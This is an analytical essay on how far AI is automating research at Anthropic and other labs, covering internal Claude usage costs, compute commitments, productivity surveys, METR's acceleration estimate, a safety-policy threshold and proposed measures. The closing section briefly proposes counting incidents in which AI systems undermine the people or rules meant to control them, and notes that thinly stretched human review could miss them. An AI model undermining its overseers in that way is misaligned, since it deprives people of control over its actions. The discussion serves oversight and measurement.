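*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that human attention now limits how much the company gets out of its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Requiring that much reading would lose Anthropic much of the speed it is paying for, so it has a financial reason to settle for lighter supervision as the agents multiply.

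### Claude's bill and the payroll

According to the October filing, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value exceeded the company's monthly personnel spending, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, points out that these values are notional. They measure what an outside customer would have paid at list prices, which Anthropic doesn't charge itself.

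A 250-fold rise in eight months is about the same as doubling every month. But almost any figure can grow that fast from a small enough base, so the comparison with the payroll is more informative.

The cost to Anthropic of this internal use depends on whether it had chips to spare. Epoch AI cites a report that the company's gross margin in 2025 was 40%, meaning it spent about $60 on computing for every $100 of sales. If internal use cost the same to serve, work worth $100 at list prices cost Anthropic $60, or less if customers usually get discounts. If chips were scarce, using them internally meant turning away a customer who might have paid close to $100.

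Even at the lower figure, the cost probably passed the payroll soon after April. If use was doubling every month, the cost would have risen from $60 to $100 in less than a month.

The payroll figure leaves out shares, so it understates the cost of Anthropic's staff. In Cottier and colleagues' estimates for four earlier models, shares made up a large part of researchers' pay. Therefore, if the value of internal use has passed the full cost of Anthropic's staff, it did so after April.

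The figure also covers more than research. Wilmers and colleagues describe sales staff who close more deals and employees who process more contracts with Claude's help. But the figure values only the use of Claude itself. If an agent spends $50 on Claude to design an experiment that then runs on $5,000 of chips, only the $50 should count. The figure could therefore be well above or well below what Anthropic spends on automating research.

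By August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, because an agent may finish in ten minutes a job that would take a person all day, or may spend all night on an approach that doesn't work.

Junior jobs have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. This is modest evidence that managers trust AI agents with work they used to give beginners, since a company that hired too few people because it believed its own publicity would soon fall behind. But companies often shift toward senior hires as they grow, even without AI.

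### $895 billion in commitments

The amendment of 2 November also contained results for July to September. Revenue was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts.

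Customers' growing demand could explain all of that emergency renting. But Anthropic could also have freed chips by restricting its own use of Claude. Instead, by the end of September it was using Claude more than 250 times as much as in January. Because it was paying a premium for chips, Anthropic presumably thought most of that use was worth the money. This is better evidence of a commercial incentive than any forecast in the filing, although Anthropic doesn't say how much of the $5.0 billion went to its own work.

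Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo says they extend over the next two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they come to about $45 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic therefore expects a large computing bill, and in the earlier formula a larger bill makes any percentage saving more valuable. The commitments don't show how it will divide the chips between customers and research, or between agents and people.

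About $121.3 billion of the total will go to Google, which also builds AI models. Google could have kept the chips for Google DeepMind's research, but it agreed to rent them to Anthropic, a rival. This suggests that Google expects to earn at least as much from renting out these chips as from using them for more research. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which makes the deal more attractive than it would be with another competitor. Still, a company that expected extra research computing to give it a decisive lead would be reluctant to rent out so much of it.

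### Experiments, final training runs and serving

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies by category. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The figures for the third, Anthropic, come from press reports near the end of 2025 and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
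|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies. MiniMax spent nearly three times its revenue on it, and about three times its total staff costs. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue, and about 2.5 times its total staff costs. Cutting research compute costs by a given percentage would therefore have saved these two companies more than cutting staff costs by the same percentage.

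The companies spend most of this money on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs for the models they released took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

For the Chinese companies, they took the total from the accounts and calculated the cost of the final runs themselves. They divided the number of operations each model needed by the speed of the chips, allowed for idle time, and multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because its video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. These are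 shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $4.5 billion on work other than final training runs. If all of that $4.5 billion went to experiments, a tool that let researchers learn as much from 10% fewer experiments would have saved OpenAI $450 million. Cutting the cost of its final runs by 10% would have saved only about $50 million. Architecture search and learned optimizers were meant to produce better designs and cheaper training runs, so they mostly offered the smaller saving. An agent that chooses experiments well could provide the larger one.

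Spending on research compute is a poor measure of spending on automation, because it could stay almost the same even if a company's research went from entirely manual to entirely automated. Suppose a researcher plans 50 experiments that use $1 million of compute. The company has spent $1 million on research compute and nothing on automation. If an AI agent plans the same 50 experiments the next year, the company still spends $1 million to run them, and may spend only a few thousand dollars more to run the agent's language model.

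A better estimate would add up three costs: running the agents, training them in research skills that customers don't need, and any extra experiments the agents run. None of these companies reports them separately in its published accounts.

### A start-up without a chatbot to sell

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the models they use for research, so start-ups that sell no such models provide clearer evidence of what automated research is worth.

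Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion, about two months after it launched. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, had led Google's work on using AI to arrange the components on a chip. They want AI to design better chips, which would train better AI, which would design the next chips. Because this loop includes hardware, it avoids a constraint that worries researchers at Epoch AI, a fixed supply of computing.

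Investors who pay that much for such a young company clearly think the idea could be valuable. But chip makers would pay for faster design work even if the loop never closed, so their investment is also an imperfect test. And $300 million is small compared with the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term computing in three months.

### More code and faster progress

Anthropic's main measure of results is the share of its code that Claude writes, which had passed 80% by May 2026. Its leaders have given figures of 90% or more, mostly because they include scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only code that engineers added to the company's main codebase. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity,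 since more code isn't necessarily better code.

Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes up 40% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer finishes all their work in 65% of the original time, or about 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. Anthropic ran into this limit when people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company now has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. In a test on old code, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website.

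Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had never thought the problem worth four years of an engineer's salary, so the fixes saved the company much less than that.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

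People can badly misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial shows that the staff's own estimates are weak evidence of how large the gain is. It doesn't suggest that Claude slows anyone down, because today's agents are far better than the tools in the trial.

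In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR had access to internal data and compared the current pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate is more useful than estimates of individual output because it concerns the rate of progress.

If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be below 1.5. AI therefore speeds up progress by more than a third and at most doubles its pace. Both figures are well below the fourfold gain that staff reported, but all three could be right, because researchers who produce four times as much may still have to wait for chips, and some of their extra output may matter little to the next model.

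A third is already a large effect by the standards of AutoML. But outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers speed up too. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where agents are strongest.

Google DeepMind's results with AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, are narrower but easier to interpret, because engineers could measure them without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. But Google DeepMind hasn't said what the searches cost, so outsiders can't compare the return with the investment. That comparison is also difficult for Anthropic, since outsiders know only a little about its investment and have only a rough idea of the return.

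### Passing a threshold on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amendment on 2 November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, based on internal estimates and what it expected of future models. In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met the threshold.

No existing model had suddenly improved in those eight days. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic based its decision on expected models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore a very well-informed forecast, and it adds little to METR's estimate as a measurement of what has already happened.

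凤凰网 reports that, in the same risk factors, Anthropic admitted it had failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and that this could happen again. If the company can miss a speed-up, outsiders have little chance of spotting one from code counts and staff surveys.

### Do the claims just help sell shares?

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors and suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some critics also saw the warning as an attempt to bring in regulation that would hold back competitors, especially makers of open models, according to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*.

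This objection is stronger because so much money is at stake. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls Anthropic's share sale the largest in history. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Its *S-1/A-3*, an amendment from the week of the sale, lists 825 million shares, which comes to about $68 billion for the company and the existing shareholders who sold. If talk of self-improving AI raised the price by 1%, that talk was worth nearly $700 million.

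A share-sale filing is more reliable than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements, but it can still be wrong. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the regulator hasn't judged the accuracy of the contents. The third-quarter results are unaudited, the value of internal use isn't an ordinary accounting figure, and the statement about the threshold is a prediction.

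Risk factors are also biased, because lawyers have reason to include a warning even if the people who wrote it consider the event unlikely. A company that warns of a danger has some legal protection if it happens, and is unlikely to be sued if progress turns out slower than the warning implied. In this case, both the lawyers and the marketing department would favour saying that Claude may soon transform AI research.

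Other evidence is harder to dismiss as marketing. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. A company that wanted to exaggerate before a share sale would have overstated it. Passing the threshold also inconveniences the company by bringing its extra safety rules into force. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which led to a loss that investors could see just before they bought shares.

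The company may also have several motives, since the same announcement can serve different groups inside it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said after the June warning that an AI lab contains people who think about marketing and capital, researchers who want to build the next model, and others who sincerely worry about the future.

On balance, the sceptics have a good case against taking the predictions at face value, particularly the prediction that AI will soon automate its own development, but a much weaker case that Anthropic doesn't want to automate its research. Its employees use an enormous amount of Claude while chips are expensive, and the company gains nothing from waste it could easily stop. It is still uncertain how much of that use goes on research and how much it speeds the research up.

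### Measures that would settle more

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can't answer such questions, because a model that can do a task in a test may not be doing it at work. They propose that companies and outside organisations track automation and its effects directly, using measures such as these:

- the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, rather than on people
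- how researchers divide their time
- incidents in which an AI system undermines the people or rules that are meant to control it

The capital share should rise as machines take over work from people. A rough estimate for the Chinese companies puts computing at 75% of combined spending on research computing and staff at MiniMax, and 72% at Z.ai. The staff costs include every employee, not just researchers, so the true shares are probably higher. But the shares would be high even without automation, because training language models takes so many chips, and they would also rise if chips became more expensive. To detect automation, a company would have to count the computing used by its research agents separately.

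How researchers spend their time is a more relevant measure. If they spend 10% of their week writing code instead of 50%, and the company still adds as much code, software has taken over most of the coding. But if they spend the saved time checking the agents' work, the gain is smaller than it appears. Wilmers and colleagues have found signs of this, as employees turn to "meta-work" such as building tools to keep track of their agents.

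The number of incidents helps show whether human supervision remains meaningful as research speeds up. A company could report few incidents because its agents behave well or because its overworked reviewers miss them, so the count needs to come with a measure of how much of the agents' work people review. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety.

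Companies could publish most of these figures without revealing their methods. Learning that a rival's researchers spend 15% of their time reviewing agents' code wouldn't help anyone train a better model, unlike the details that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The total cost of research agents is more sensitive, because competitors would learn from it how heavily the company is betting on agents.
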